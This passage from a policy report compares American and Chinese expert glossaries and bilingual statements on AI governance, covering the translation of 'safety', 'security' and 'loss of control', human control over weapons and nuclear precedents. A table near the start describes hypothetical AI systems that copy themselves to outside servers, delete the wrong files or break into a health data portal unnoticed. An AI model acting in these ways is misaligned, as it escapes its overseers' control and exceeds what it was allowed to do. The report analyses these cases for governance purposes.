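Li then describes two types of loss of control. In "behavioral loss of control", an AI agent leaves its intended course because of a mismatched objective, a resource management failure or gradual drift. English speakers would recognize this as a safety problem. The second type is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in which extremists or terrorists use an AI system to learn how to design, make or use them. The broad usage predates Li, who took this type from version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance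 Framework*.

English speakers would normally call the second type misuse. The chatbot may be working as its developers designed it, and the terrorist directs it without difficulty, but dangerous knowledge has escaped control. The Chinese phrase allows this reading because *shikong* can describe anything that is out of control, such as prices or an epidemic. But the case fits awkwardly with Li's general definition, which is about how an AI system operates.

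The four cases below show how the two definitions differ in practice. The first three are invented, and the fourth is the OpenAI incident in Australia. The verdicts are interpretations of the definitions, not rulings by either team.

| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside servers and its developers cannot stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
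| An AI agent deletes the wrong files and its operator switches it off at once | Probably not | Loss of control, because it did not follow the intended objective |
| A terrorist gets instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot that is working normally | No | Loss of control over weapons knowledge |
| An agent breaks into a health institute's data portal, and its developer does not notice for about two months | Depends on whether failing to notice means being "unable" to oversee | Loss of control, because the developer did not intend it |

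An agreement to report every "loss of control" would therefore require more reports from a government that used Li's definition. Each government could suspect the other of bad faith, even if both kept the agreement.

Like the Chinese experts, Brookings sometimes uses a broad sense of control. Its definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" has two versions. In the first, governments cannot stop a technical chain reaction. The second can begin with a government deliberately using an AI weapon, if governments then lose confidence in their ability to tell which actions will escalate the conflict. In that case the crisis is out of control even if the weapon works perfectly. An interpreter would probably use *shikong* for this too.

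Li's entry also borrows two tests from international law, which courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organize or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the specific act. Li suggests applying these tests to AI systems in place of armed groups. A military that deployed a swarm of drones could then have overall control of the swarm without effective control of a particular strike. This might help lawyers assign responsibility, but unlike an armed group, an AI system may make decisions in a way the state designed. The American entry has no comparable legal discussion.

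After the two definitions were published, more than 40 participants again worked on terminology for loss of control at the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026). CISS lists the misuse of AI by non-state actors as a separate topic of the same meeting. The Chinese team can evidently treat the two as separate agenda topics, even though Li's entry includes one in the other.

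### Trustworthy AI and "social security"

American officials often speak of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, treating trustworthiness as a separate quality. The glossaries suggest that "trustworthy", like "safe" and "secure", is hard to match in Chinese.

Brookings quotes a Defense Department strategy that says trust comes from building AI systems to align with society's core values and minimize harm to people and communities. The strategy also says that a testable definition is still "a work in progress" and that no method exists for measuring how much users trust an AI system.

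The Chinese definition begins with aims for AI development, which should put people first and increase human well-being "on the premise of ensuring social security". In American English, Social Security is the public pension program, and readers elsewhere may think of welfare benefits. The original Chinese term, *shehui anquan* (社会安全), means the safety or security of society, not welfare, which would be *shehui baozhang* (社会保障). "Public safety" or "the security of society" would have been clearer.

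Even a better translation would not settle what the phrase covers. *Shehui anquan* could cover protection from accidents and crime, and a Chinese official might also include the prevention of unrest. A footnote here in the Chinese glossary cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, among other sources, so the team probably used the phrase because it was already official language. The English version omits the footnote, so its readers cannot tell that the strange expression may have come from a government document.

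The Chinese team also limits transparency, which it includes under trustworthy AI. Under its definition, people should be able to understand how a system makes decisions and uses data, but transparency must not harm "national interests" (the usual translation of *guojia liyi*, 国家利益) or the interests of stakeholders. The American definition, taken from a US standards agency, has no such exception. The US government also keeps military AI secret, so the two governments may behave more alike than the definitions suggest. The difference would matter if they signed a commitment to "transparency", because a Chinese negotiator could argue that the exception was part of the word's meaning.

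Under "reliability", the Chinese team asks that a system achieve its goals in varied conditions, resist malicious attacks to some extent, and have a fallback when something goes badly wrong. Lin and colleagues would class resistance to attack as security and the fallback as a safety measure. A Chinese expert with this entry in mind may read "trustworthy" in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" as already covering much of "safe" and "secure".

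### Human control over weapons

The American definition of meaningful human control comes from a 2015 think-tank paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre and has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested for effective control, and its operators must be properly trained.

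The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" but a concept from scholars' papers. The team takes it to mean that a human confirms the weapon's work at critical points, such as verifying the target, locking on to it and carrying out the strike. The team's Chinese term is *you mudi de renlei kongzhi* (有目的的人类控制), literally "purposeful human control". *You yiyi de* (有意义的) would be closer to "meaningful".

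Suppose a tired operator presses "confirm" three times in ten seconds, each time seeing only the computer's recommendation. The operator has literally met the Chinese requirement, but has hardly made the informed decision that the American one calls for. Now suppose a well-trained officer, fully informed about an area, launches a thoroughly tested missile that picks out an enemy vehicle there by itself. The officer could argue that this meets all three American conditions, but it would not satisfy the Chinese team, because no human confirmed the target before the strike.

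Negotiators could combine the two approaches by requiring an informed person to confirm each critical step. But neither government has committed to either definition. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Brookings lists as a separate item.

The Chinese glossary explains in more detail what it could mean for AI to remain under human control, an idea Xi repeated in Shenzhen. The team treats "human control" as another name for controllability, which requires that people be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, interrupt and stop an AI system, and that a human bear final responsibility for it. This demanding definition is the experts' own, from 2024, and Chinese officials have not said that Xi's phrase means the same thing. Brookings defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate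 and manage how a system makes decisions and what it produces. It puts the ability to switch a system off under "governability", a word that interpreters could easily confuse with the "governance" of AI by governments.

The entries on autonomous weapons differ for reasons of policy, so changing the translation would not reconcile them. The American definition covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override them. The Chinese team repeats its government's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. An unacceptable weapon must be lethal, act without any human control throughout its mission, have no means of termination, kill indiscriminately, and evolve through learning in ways people did not predict. Any weapon that can be switched off therefore falls outside this category. If Washington proposed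 restrictions on "autonomous weapons" and Beijing answered with its list of five features, they would be talking about very different sets of weapons.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

Brookings defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or would immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Its definition of an existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world.

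The American team took these thresholds, which were not designed for AI, from *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about US defense planning in the 1960s. Planners at the time used similar figures to decide how much of the Soviet Union's population and industry American nuclear weapons had to be able to destroy in retaliation.

Under the American definitions, permanent harm to 60 million Americans would fall just short of a national catastrophe, while harm to about 80,000 people in Iceland would qualify. Worldwide, the threshold is roughly 1.6 billion people. Researchers who write about existential risk usually mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The American definition requires neither, since "harm" need not mean death and most people could be unaffected.

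The Chinese experts defined both terms in Part I. In Part II, Li quoted a passage on extreme risk from TC260's Framework. It gives no percentages and describes loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's "survival and development". The mention of survival brings it closer to the usual English idea of existential risk, but "development" makes it vaguer, because a severe setback to economic progress might count.

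Chinese experts may also take "existential risk" to mean particular weapons, as Geopolitechs did before the Geneva talks. A number would at least exclude most minor incidents, and officials would know from a list of weapons what to look for. The teams discussed the ranking of AI risks again at the Munich meeting in February 2026, so they do not seem to consider the matter settled.

### What participants say the work achieved

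Xiao told the webinar that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts. Xiao also said that political tension had made progress harder and limited it to some degree, and that each new round of sanctions made the talks more difficult.

Dong said the terminology work kept the conversation going when more substantive discussion had become difficult. It gave the two teams "conceptual meeting points". When they discussed meaningful human control, for instance, they also learned how each country's technical traditions and ideas about security shaped its experts' views. China Daily quoted Dong as saying that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

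Meserole gave the glossary less weight. He mentioned it alongside the scenarios as one of several ways to focus on the issues and set aside the wider rivalry, and he singled out the early memos for their effect. All of these speakers were participants describing their own project, at an event its organizers held to explain it. Their accounts are good evidence of what the experts learned from one another, but weaker evidence of any effect on governments.

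Kahl went a little further, saying that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and that he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in Lima. He did not say that the glossary had produced the agreement, but Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to pay for the dialogue, said of human control over nuclear weapons that "it came from the publication of a common glossary".

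The dates do not support Forrest's claim. The teams published their lists in August 2024, eleven weeks before Lima, but Brookings had already reported in April that the teams had reached an understanding on nuclear weapons. The six terms they had discussed in Munich by then did not include nuclear weapons or human control. The Lima sentence also uses ordinary words that both governments could translate without a glossary.

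The experts exchanged lists and argued about definitions long before they published anything, and some had ties to policymakers. The Chinese working group of 14 included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The experts' years of discussing control over weapons may at least have made the Lima wording easier to accept, but the official talks in Geneva may have done so instead. No public document connects the wording to the working group.

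Such a connection would be hard to find. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can take up ideas from a Track II dialogue or walk away from them with "total deniability". A government that values this deniability has little reason to say where it got a sentence.

On the same podcast, Ryan Hass of Brookings called the Biden administration's one official meeting on AI "shambolic". He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and the results. Hass had moderated the glossary webinar and praised the terminology work there, so he would probably have named vocabulary as a cause if he thought it was one.

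### Whether parallel definitions settle anything

Two lists of definitions do not settle which word an interpreter should choose, and neither list is binding. Brookings states that its definitions are not official and that government policy will supersede them. A skeptic could add that diplomats will eventually need a common text, and that the experts planned one document but spent years producing two.

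Dong answers that the differences are worth knowing. The definitions of loss of control are the best example. Because the lists are separate, readers can see that the Chinese definition includes terrorists who learn about weapons and the American one does not. A joint working group could have settled on a bland sentence about keeping AI under effective human control, which would have left both sides believing that they agreed. Negotiators could begin with what the two definitions share, a system that people can no longer oversee, and decide separately whether to include the rest.

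This defense works only for terms that the teams chose to define. They did not define artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass human abilities in every area, although the webinar panel spent much of its time on it. Lu doubted that present methods would lead to it, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists disagreed among themselves. A definition would not resolve that dispute, because it is mainly about what the technology can do. Definitions are more useful for "safety" and "security", since much of the difficulty with those words is about what they cover.

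Xiao's later writing shows what an entry might have clarified. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by Xiao with "AI Safety" in its English title and *rengong zhineng anquan* in its Chinese one. The essay focuses mainly on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in biology. Lin and colleagues would call both security problems, but both would count as safety problems under the usage in Bengio's report. Xiao's English is therefore not mistaken, but an American official who saw only the title might expect an essay about misaligned machines.

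Definitions can also reflect a government's position. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that defining AI risk has become an area of international competition, in which countries and companies promote accounts that suit their interests. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons fits this description because it includes an argument from a government paper that general prohibitions could damage countries' legitimate defense. Many of the American entries likewise repeat Pentagon policy. Dong thinks governments should treat this competition as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. Scholars can learn from competing definitions in this way, but officials running a channel for AI incidents have less time to do so, because they must decide on the day whether to use it.

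In an article that Tsinghua CISS published in September 2026, Xiao suggested borrowing categories from outside the two countries and recommended the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and his co-authors, as a framework for the new official talks. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions, which include loss of control, and wider effects on society. A terrorist learning about weapons from a chatbot would come under malicious use, so the two governments could discuss Li's second type of case without first agreeing on whether it is a loss of control.

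## Separate Chinese words for safety and security

Xiao's suggestion would let the two governments discuss particular dangers without settling what "safety" covers. Another approach is to give "safety" and "security" different Chinese words. Nuclear specialists already call nuclear safety *he anquan* (核安全) and nuclear security *he anbao* (核安保). *He* means "nuclear", and *anbao* suggests guarding something against people who mean harm.

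### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

At a nuclear power station, a pump failure that overheats the reactor is a safety problem, while the theft of nuclear fuel is a security problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, issues safety standards for the first kind of problem and security guidance for the second. It also publishes a glossary covering both fields, mainly to keep terms consistent, according to *IAEA Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022), a notice from TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology service. The agency uses *he anbao* in the Chinese titles of its security publications, such as a guide to detecting nuclear material that has escaped official control.

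The IAEA previously used a different word for security, *bao'an* (保安). Its Chinese *Safety Glossary* (2007) gives the name of its department for nuclear safety and security as 核安全和核保安司. *Bao'an* has the same two characters as *anbao* in reverse order, and in everyday speech it can also mean a security guard. By 2022 the agency had switched to *anbao*.

### What Chinese officials call nuclear security

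Chinese political leaders have not followed the IAEA's usage closely. The Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016, dealt mainly with keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. By the IAEA's usage they should have been *he anbao* summits, but their Chinese name is *He anquan fenghui* (核安全峰会).

The name appears in a bilingual extract from Xi Jinping's speech at the third summit, in The Hague in March 2014. The English version refers to China tightening "nuclear safety measures", although the meeting was about security. Xi also said that all nuclear materials and facilities had effective *anquan baozhang* (安全保障), roughly "protection of their safety and security". The translator wrote that they were "placed under effective safeguards". To a nuclear specialist, "safeguards" means IAEA checks that a country is not diverting material to weapons, but Xi's sentence does not mention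 such checks.

The Chinese government used *he anquan* just as broadly in a September 2019 white paper, titled "Nuclear Safety in China" in English. China Daily's text of the white paper describes Chinese contributions to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund as part of the work on nuclear safety. In a bilingual edition, the list of treaties "in the field of nuclear safety" includes one on the physical protection of nuclear material and another against nuclear terrorism, both of which IAEA specialists would class as security treaties.

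Officials seem to use *he anquan* as a general term for everything that keeps nuclear technology from doing harm. This need not be careless, since *he anbao* is available when they need to refer specifically to security. But an American who hears *he anquan* from a Chinese diplomat cannot assume that the subject is accidents, even though the nuclear field has a separate word for security.

### The scientists' glossary of 2008

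Scientists from the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament had been discussing nuclear arms control for almost 20 years before they published a joint glossary. They had interpreters and bilingual members, but still found that they often understood the same terms differently. Their *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in April 2008.

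The groups decided on the project in April 2006 and had agreed on about 1,000 terms by November 2007. The Chinese scientists drafted the first list. The two teams then worked mostly by e-mail, with a few joint meetings, and experts in both countries reviewed the draft.

The teams could move quickly because most terms only needed a translation. When a term had one meaning but several possible equivalents in the other language, they agreed on a definition and printed it in both languages. When a term had several meanings within one language, they usually agreed on a translation but listed the different definitions. For example, "nuclear weapon" has four definitions. The one from NATO, the Western military alliance, covers only the assembly that explodes, while the Russian one includes the means of delivering and controlling it. Negotiators can see from the entry that a limit on "nuclear weapons"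 may or may not apply to missiles, depending on the definition.

The scientists' rule for choosing definitions was to prefer international documents, then government documents, then established reference works. If they could not agree on a meaning, they wanted each side at least to understand the other's usage. Brookings defends the separate AI glossaries on the same grounds.

Safety and security have separate entries in the case of nuclear weapons:

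| English term | Chinese term | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon safety | 核武器安全性 (*he wuqi anquanxing*) | The ability to avoid accidents caused by misuse, gradual deterioration or a sudden fault |
| Nuclear weapon security | 核武器保安性 (*he wuqi bao'anxing*) | The ability of a weapon, and of the equipment and people around it, to prevent unauthorized use |

The ending *-xing* (性) turns each word into a quality, as "-ness" does in English. A related entry, on the "surety" of nuclear weapons, lists four qualities: safety, security, reliability and control. The Chinese version uses a different word for each. A translator could also use a different word for each adjective in the American phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, without repeating *anquan* or replacing "secure" with "reliable".

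The scientists did not apply the distinction throughout the book. Its English title refers to nuclear security, but its Chinese title is *He anquan shuyu* (核安全术语), literally "*he anquan* terms".

### The glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states

Governments took longer to produce a glossary with far fewer terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They set up a working group on terminology in 2011 and published a first glossary in 2015, with China coordinating. A second phase ran from 2019 to 2021, with three meetings in Beijing and one in London. The resulting glossary, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), has 60 new terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

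At the Brookings webinar, Xiao cited this glossary as a precedent for AI. Xiao said it had taken "ten years of difficult discussions" and asked why China and the United States could not do the same if five nuclear powers had managed it. The ten years cover both editions, and the first took about four.

The working group decided by consensus, so any of the five could block an entry. The glossary's foreword does not identify the disputed terms or explain how the group settled them, and the group may have left out terms that divided the governments. The foreword states that the glossary has no legal status and commits nobody to a position in future negotiations. This must have made agreement easier, since a government could accept a definition without worrying that another would later treat it as a promise.

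The group also avoided some arguments by taking its definition of nuclear safety word for word from the IAEA's 2018 safety glossary. The glossary defines it as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation risks. All five governments belong to the IAEA. No organization of similar standing has defined AI safety for both the United States and China, so negotiators on AI would have to write more of the text themselves.

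The chapter on nuclear safety and security is called 核安全与安保 in Chinese, with *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security. The five governments did not define nuclear security. The security part has only four entries: a device meant to expose the public to radiation, a device that scatters radioactive material, the theft of such material, and the rule that at least two authorized people must be present to detect improper access. Readers can infer from these entries that security concerns deliberate acts.

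Chinese can make the distinction naturally, as one entry in a later chapter shows. The entry concerns equipment that inspectors use at another country's nuclear site. The host country needs to be sure that the equipment meets "safety and security requirements", has no hidden functions and will not reveal secrets. The Chinese version uses 安全性和安保性 (*anquanxing he anbaoxing*) for "safety and security".

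The Russian version of the same sentence uses only *bezopasnost* (безопасность), which, like *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Russian specialists normally mark nuclear security by adding an adjective that means "physical", but the drafters left it out here. The Chinese in this entry is therefore more precise than the Russian.

In this glossary, the group used *anbao* for the security of materials and equipment but kept *anquan* for relations between states. For example, a "positive security assurance", which is a promise to help a country without nuclear weapons if it suffers or faces a nuclear attack, is called *jiji anquan baozheng* (积极安全保证).

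The examples below show how far Chinese usage varies for the one English word "security":

| English | Chinese | Word for "security" |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's Department of Nuclear Safety and Security, in 2007 | 核安全和核保安司 | *Bao'an* |
| Nuclear weapon security, in the scientists' glossary of 2008 | 核武器保安性 | *Bao'an* |
| Nuclear Security Glossary, the title of the same book | 核安全术语 | *Anquan* |
| Nuclear Security Summit, in 2014 | 核安全峰会 | *Anquan* |
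| Nuclear security, in the P5 glossary of 2022 | 核安保 | *Anbao* |
| Positive security assurances, in the same glossary | 积极安全保证 | *Anquan* |

Nuclear experts still have translation problems to solve. Zhu (2025) devotes a paper, *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”*, to a single term and hopes that Chinese and American cooperation on the subject could help stabilize relations. The term refers to measures against the unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. By the scientists' definitions, unauthorized use is a security problem, while a launch caused by a fault or an operator's error is a safety problem. Even with a separate word for each, a translator needs a third expression for a concept that includes both.

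### Zhao's proposal for computing

In May 2026 Zhao proposed that Chinese computer scientists and engineers translate "security" as *anbao* and keep *anquan* mainly for "safety". "AI safety" would remain *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), and "AI security" would become *rengong zhineng anbao* (人工智能安保). Zhao supports the choice of *anbao* with examples of its use in public administration, such as an *anbao* committee that the Chinese embassy in Peru formed with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies.

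Zhao also considered *anfang* (安防) and *baomixing* (保密性). *Anfang* makes Chinese readers think of burglar alarms, surveillance cameras and door locks, so it sounds too narrow for cryptography or the protection of an AI model. *Baomixing* means only confidentiality. *Anbao* is broader and combines easily with other words, as in *wangluo anbao* (网络安保) for cybersecurity.

To tell safety from security, Zhao uses a test from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study systems whose failure could be disastrous. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao admits that this is not a complete definition, because one kind of harm can lead to the other. For example, an emergency password that engineers add for safety can give an attacker a way in.

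The test clarifies Zhao's case of the self-driving car with the tampered software update. The argument that the car is safe is about *anquan*, but the fact that would overturn it, which specialists call a "defeater", is about *anbao*. With separate words, the reviewers would be more likely to ask for an analysis of likely attackers, evidence that the update check works, and controls on the company's suppliers.

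Misuse is harder to classify. When a terrorist gets weapons instructions from a chatbot, the system harms its surroundings, so the test points to safety. But Zhao puts misuse in both categories, defining AI security as resistance to "threats, misuse and adversarial attacks" and including "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under safety.

The Chinese version of Zhao's paper is clearer than the English version, which uses "misuse" for both safety and security. In the Chinese, misuse that belongs to safety is *wuyong* (误用), using something wrongly, and misuse that belongs to security is *lanyong* (滥用), abusing it. Similarly, the scientists' 2008 glossary includes "misuse" in its English definition of nuclear weapon safety, where the Chinese has *wu caozuo* (误操作), an operating error.

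In this case English has one word, "misuse", where Chinese has two, *lanyong* for deliberate misuse and *wuyong* for accidental misuse. An American who proposes talks on the "misuse" of AI probably means *lanyong*, but if an interpreter chose *wuyong*, the Americans would sound worried about careless users.

### Keeping official names

Zhao would keep the existing names of China's laws and standards. Writers who cite the Cybersecurity Law, for example, should keep *wangluo anquan* in its title, and can then explain that they class its subject as *wangluo anbao*. Zhao would also let journalists and the public keep using *wangluo anquan*, and asks for the new word mainly in papers, textbooks and engineering documents where the difference matters.

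Zhao regards established usage as the strongest objection, since laws, standards, university subjects and professional qualifications all use *anquan* for security. Zhao replies that this makes a change more urgent, because the ambiguity spreads into checklists and databases, where nobody can explain what a writer meant. Zhao adds that authors can start with new documents, and that *anbao* will disappear if it doesn't help them.

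The IAEA's switch from *bao'an* to *anbao* supports Zhao's view that technical vocabulary can change. But the agency controls its own publications, whereas nobody can require thousands of Chinese engineers to adopt a word. During a transition, readers would also see both *wangluo anquan* and *wangluo anbao* used for the same subject and might look for a difference between them.

Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't at first either. Zhao also likes the word's association with public protection, since attacks on cars and factories endanger people as well as data. This answer is reasonable, but the association could mislead a listener who hears *anbao* without an explanation.

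Zhao compares safety and security to the causes, symptoms and treatments of an illness, which doctors have to distinguish even though they are connected. This comparison also answers the possible objection that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. The P5 glossary supports Zhao here, since its sentence on inspection equipment requires both qualities and uses a separate word for each.

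### Whether *anbao* would work in diplomacy

Zhao's vocabulary would keep *anquan* in both "AI safety" and "national security", so it would not change the standard Chinese translation of the invented American sentence "We want to discuss AI safety, not national security".

If the American had said "AI safety, not AI security", an interpreter could have used *anbao* to preserve the contrast: 人工智能安全，而不是人工智能安保. But an official who had never seen Zhao's definitions might have taken *rengong zhineng anbao* to mean the use of AI by security guards, for example in cameras that recognize faces. The delegations would need to agree on the word beforehand.

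The Chinese term for "national security", *guojia anquan*, is unlikely to change. It is in the title of China's 2015 National Security Law, so Zhao's own rule on official names would preserve it. *Guojia anbao* (国家安保) would also be a poor replacement, since it suggests guarding officials and buildings rather than the security of the political system. The P5 governments kept *anquan* for the security of states in a glossary that uses *anbao* elsewhere.

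Chinese officials may not want a sharper distinction, because they treat AI as one field of "big security". If they called attacks on AI systems *anbao*, the link to national security would be less obvious in Chinese. Scientists might welcome this, but officials who apply the policy would have little reason to.

*Anbao* is also associated with the American alliance with Japan, a connection absent from Zhao's examples. *Anbao tiaoyue* (安保条约), "security treaty", usually refers to the treaty behind that alliance. Chinese diplomats could use *anbao* in a technical text, but they might hesitate to put it in the title of a dialogue with the United States.

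The Chinese texts on AI have so far kept to the older vocabulary. The Tsinghua team's 2024 glossary uses *anquan* even in "security and privacy", where *anbao* would have fitted well. The Chinese government's published wording on AI from the Woodside, Lima and Washington summits does not include *anbao* either. Zhao's proposal came out only in May 2026 and addresses engineers and academics, so these texts do not amount to a rejection of it.

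The word *anbao* is more likely to be adopted in technical documents than in leaders' statements. An annex to the agreement on an AI incident channel could define *anbao* incidents as deliberate attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data, and print the English term beside the Chinese one. Engineers on both sides could then classify many reports the same way. The drafters would still have to decide how to classify cases in which a terrorist uses a chatbot but nobody has attacked the chatbot itself.

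## Bilingual statements from scientist dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on AI since October 2023 and published them in Chinese and English. In the statements from Ditchley Park, Venice and London, the translators used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security" and did not use *anbao*. For some of the gravest dangers, though, the scientists named something an AI system must not do, such as copying itself without permission, instead of using either word.

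### Who meets and who signs

Four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who then headed Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR). The research group FAR.AI organized that meeting, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum has hosted the later ones with local partners.

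| Meeting | Partners | Main subject | Language of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Ditchley Foundation | Research and regulation | English |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines | Not stated |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, safety assurance, verification | English |
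| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and human control | Not stated |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | English |

Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the Ditchley statement in Chinese, followed by what it called the English original. It did the same for the Venice statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) and the London statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), and described both Chinese versions as official translations. The organizers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks from AI*, offers the Beijing and Shanghai statements in both languages but doesn't indicate which version came first.

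An English original does not mean that the Chinese signatories had less say, since two of the four founders work at Tsinghua. But differences between the Chinese and English texts of those three statements probably arose in translation, after the scientists had settled the wording.

Most signatories are academics. According to AI Safety in China, 24 people signed in Beijing, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who also directed Tsinghua CISS. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research also signed there, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Two signatories in Shanghai came from CAICT, whose white paper had used AI *anquan* in a very broad sense.

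Not everyone who attended put their name to the result. At Ditchley, Tsinghua AIR reports, only some of the participants signed.

### "Safety", "security" and "loss of control" in translation

| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | "information security and model safety" | 信息安全和模型安全 | Information *anquan* and model *anquan* |
| Ditchley | "escape human control altogether" | 完全脱离人类的控制 | Completely break away from human control |
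| Venice | "Loss of human control or malicious use" | 滥用或失控 | Abuse or loss of control |
| Venice | "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods" | 隐私保护和安全验证方法 | Privacy protection and *anquan* verification methods |
| London | "biosafety-level" | 生物安全等级 | Biological *anquan* level |
| London | "biosecurity capacity" | 生物安全能力 | Biological *anquan* capacity |

The Ditchley signatories wanted outside auditors to examine how well a company protects its information and whether its model is safe. The Chinese modifiers distinguish the two, but *moxing anquan* (模型安全) could also mean protecting the model from theft or tampering. An auditor who read it that way might check only for security in both cases and never test how the model behaves.

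In the Venice statement, "secure verification" meant checking a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. A Chinese reader could instead take the Chinese version to mean methods for verifying that AI is *anquan*. The nearby mention of privacy suggests the intended meaning, but losing the explicit meaning still matters, because a government is more likely to admit foreign inspectors if it knows they can't take any secrets with them.

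The translators handled loss of control more successfully. At Ditchley they used a phrase that specifies human control. In Venice they used *shikong*, a broad word that Li Qiang later defined to include terrorists who learn about weapons from a chatbot, but joined it with "or" to *lanyong*, deliberate misuse. In its report on the Shanghai meeting, Huanqiu (2025), the Chinese website of Global Times, similarly separates AI that escapes human control from AI that criminals exploit. Chinese experts can therefore use *shikong* in the narrower sense when they list misuse separately.

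The Chinese versions of the Ditchley and Venice statements use *hongxian* (红线), the standard equivalent, for "red lines". The term also has a diplomatic use. Xi's four red lines in Lima were subjects on which the United States must not challenge China, while the scientists' red lines are limits on machines and the companies that build them.

Even the series' English name changed. Zhang's institute called the first meeting a dialogue on "AI Safety" in *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Four months later, it called the second the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue" in *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). The translator probably just picked the other English word for *anquan*. Ignorance of the subject is an unlikely explanation, because Zhang, the institute's dean, had helped found the series.

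The institute's first report also quotes the Ditchley signatories as warning of "intolerable risks", but the English original says "unacceptable". The institute's Chinese version uses *buke rongren* (不可容忍), "intolerable", so someone apparently translated the Chinese back into English. IDAIS has a different Chinese version of the sentence on its website, with the usual word for "unacceptable".

### Where the two texts differ in substance

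Some of the larger differences between the English and Chinese texts involve words other than *anquan*. In the English text of the Ditchley statement, the signatories recommend that developers demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese text, developers "must" prove this to obtain the regulators' approval (批准, *pizhun*). The English could describe a regulator who reviews evidence but has no formal power to refuse approval, while the Chinese sounds like a licensing system. Such a system would be familiar in China, where companies submit test materials before they launch a chatbot.

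The Venice signatories proposed requiring developers to make a "safety case" before deploying any model whose abilities exceed a set threshold. The term comes from engineering and means a reasoned argument that a system is safe. The Chinese summary of this proposal requires a convincing argument when a model exceeds the threshold, but omits the words "prior to deploying". A later passage partly restores the timing by allowing governments to require expert approval before further training or deployment. The translators also used three expressions for "safety case": an argument, then *anquan anli* (安全案例), which suggests an example, and then *anquan baogao* (安全报告), a safety report.

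The translation of "incident" could matter more to the two governments. At Ditchley and in Venice, the signatories wanted governments to track "AI incidents", but both Chinese texts use *shigu* (事故), which normally means an accident. In their own channel, the governments use the more neutral *shijian*. An official following the scientists' Chinese text might report a model that malfunctioned but not one that hackers stole, while English readers would expect reports of both.

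The closing warning of the London statement has different numbers in English and Chinese. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. In Chinese, it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, which makes the financial stakes roughly ten times smaller and the human stakes ten times larger. These are surely translation slips, perhaps because Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million. They show that an "official translation" has not necessarily been checked word by word.

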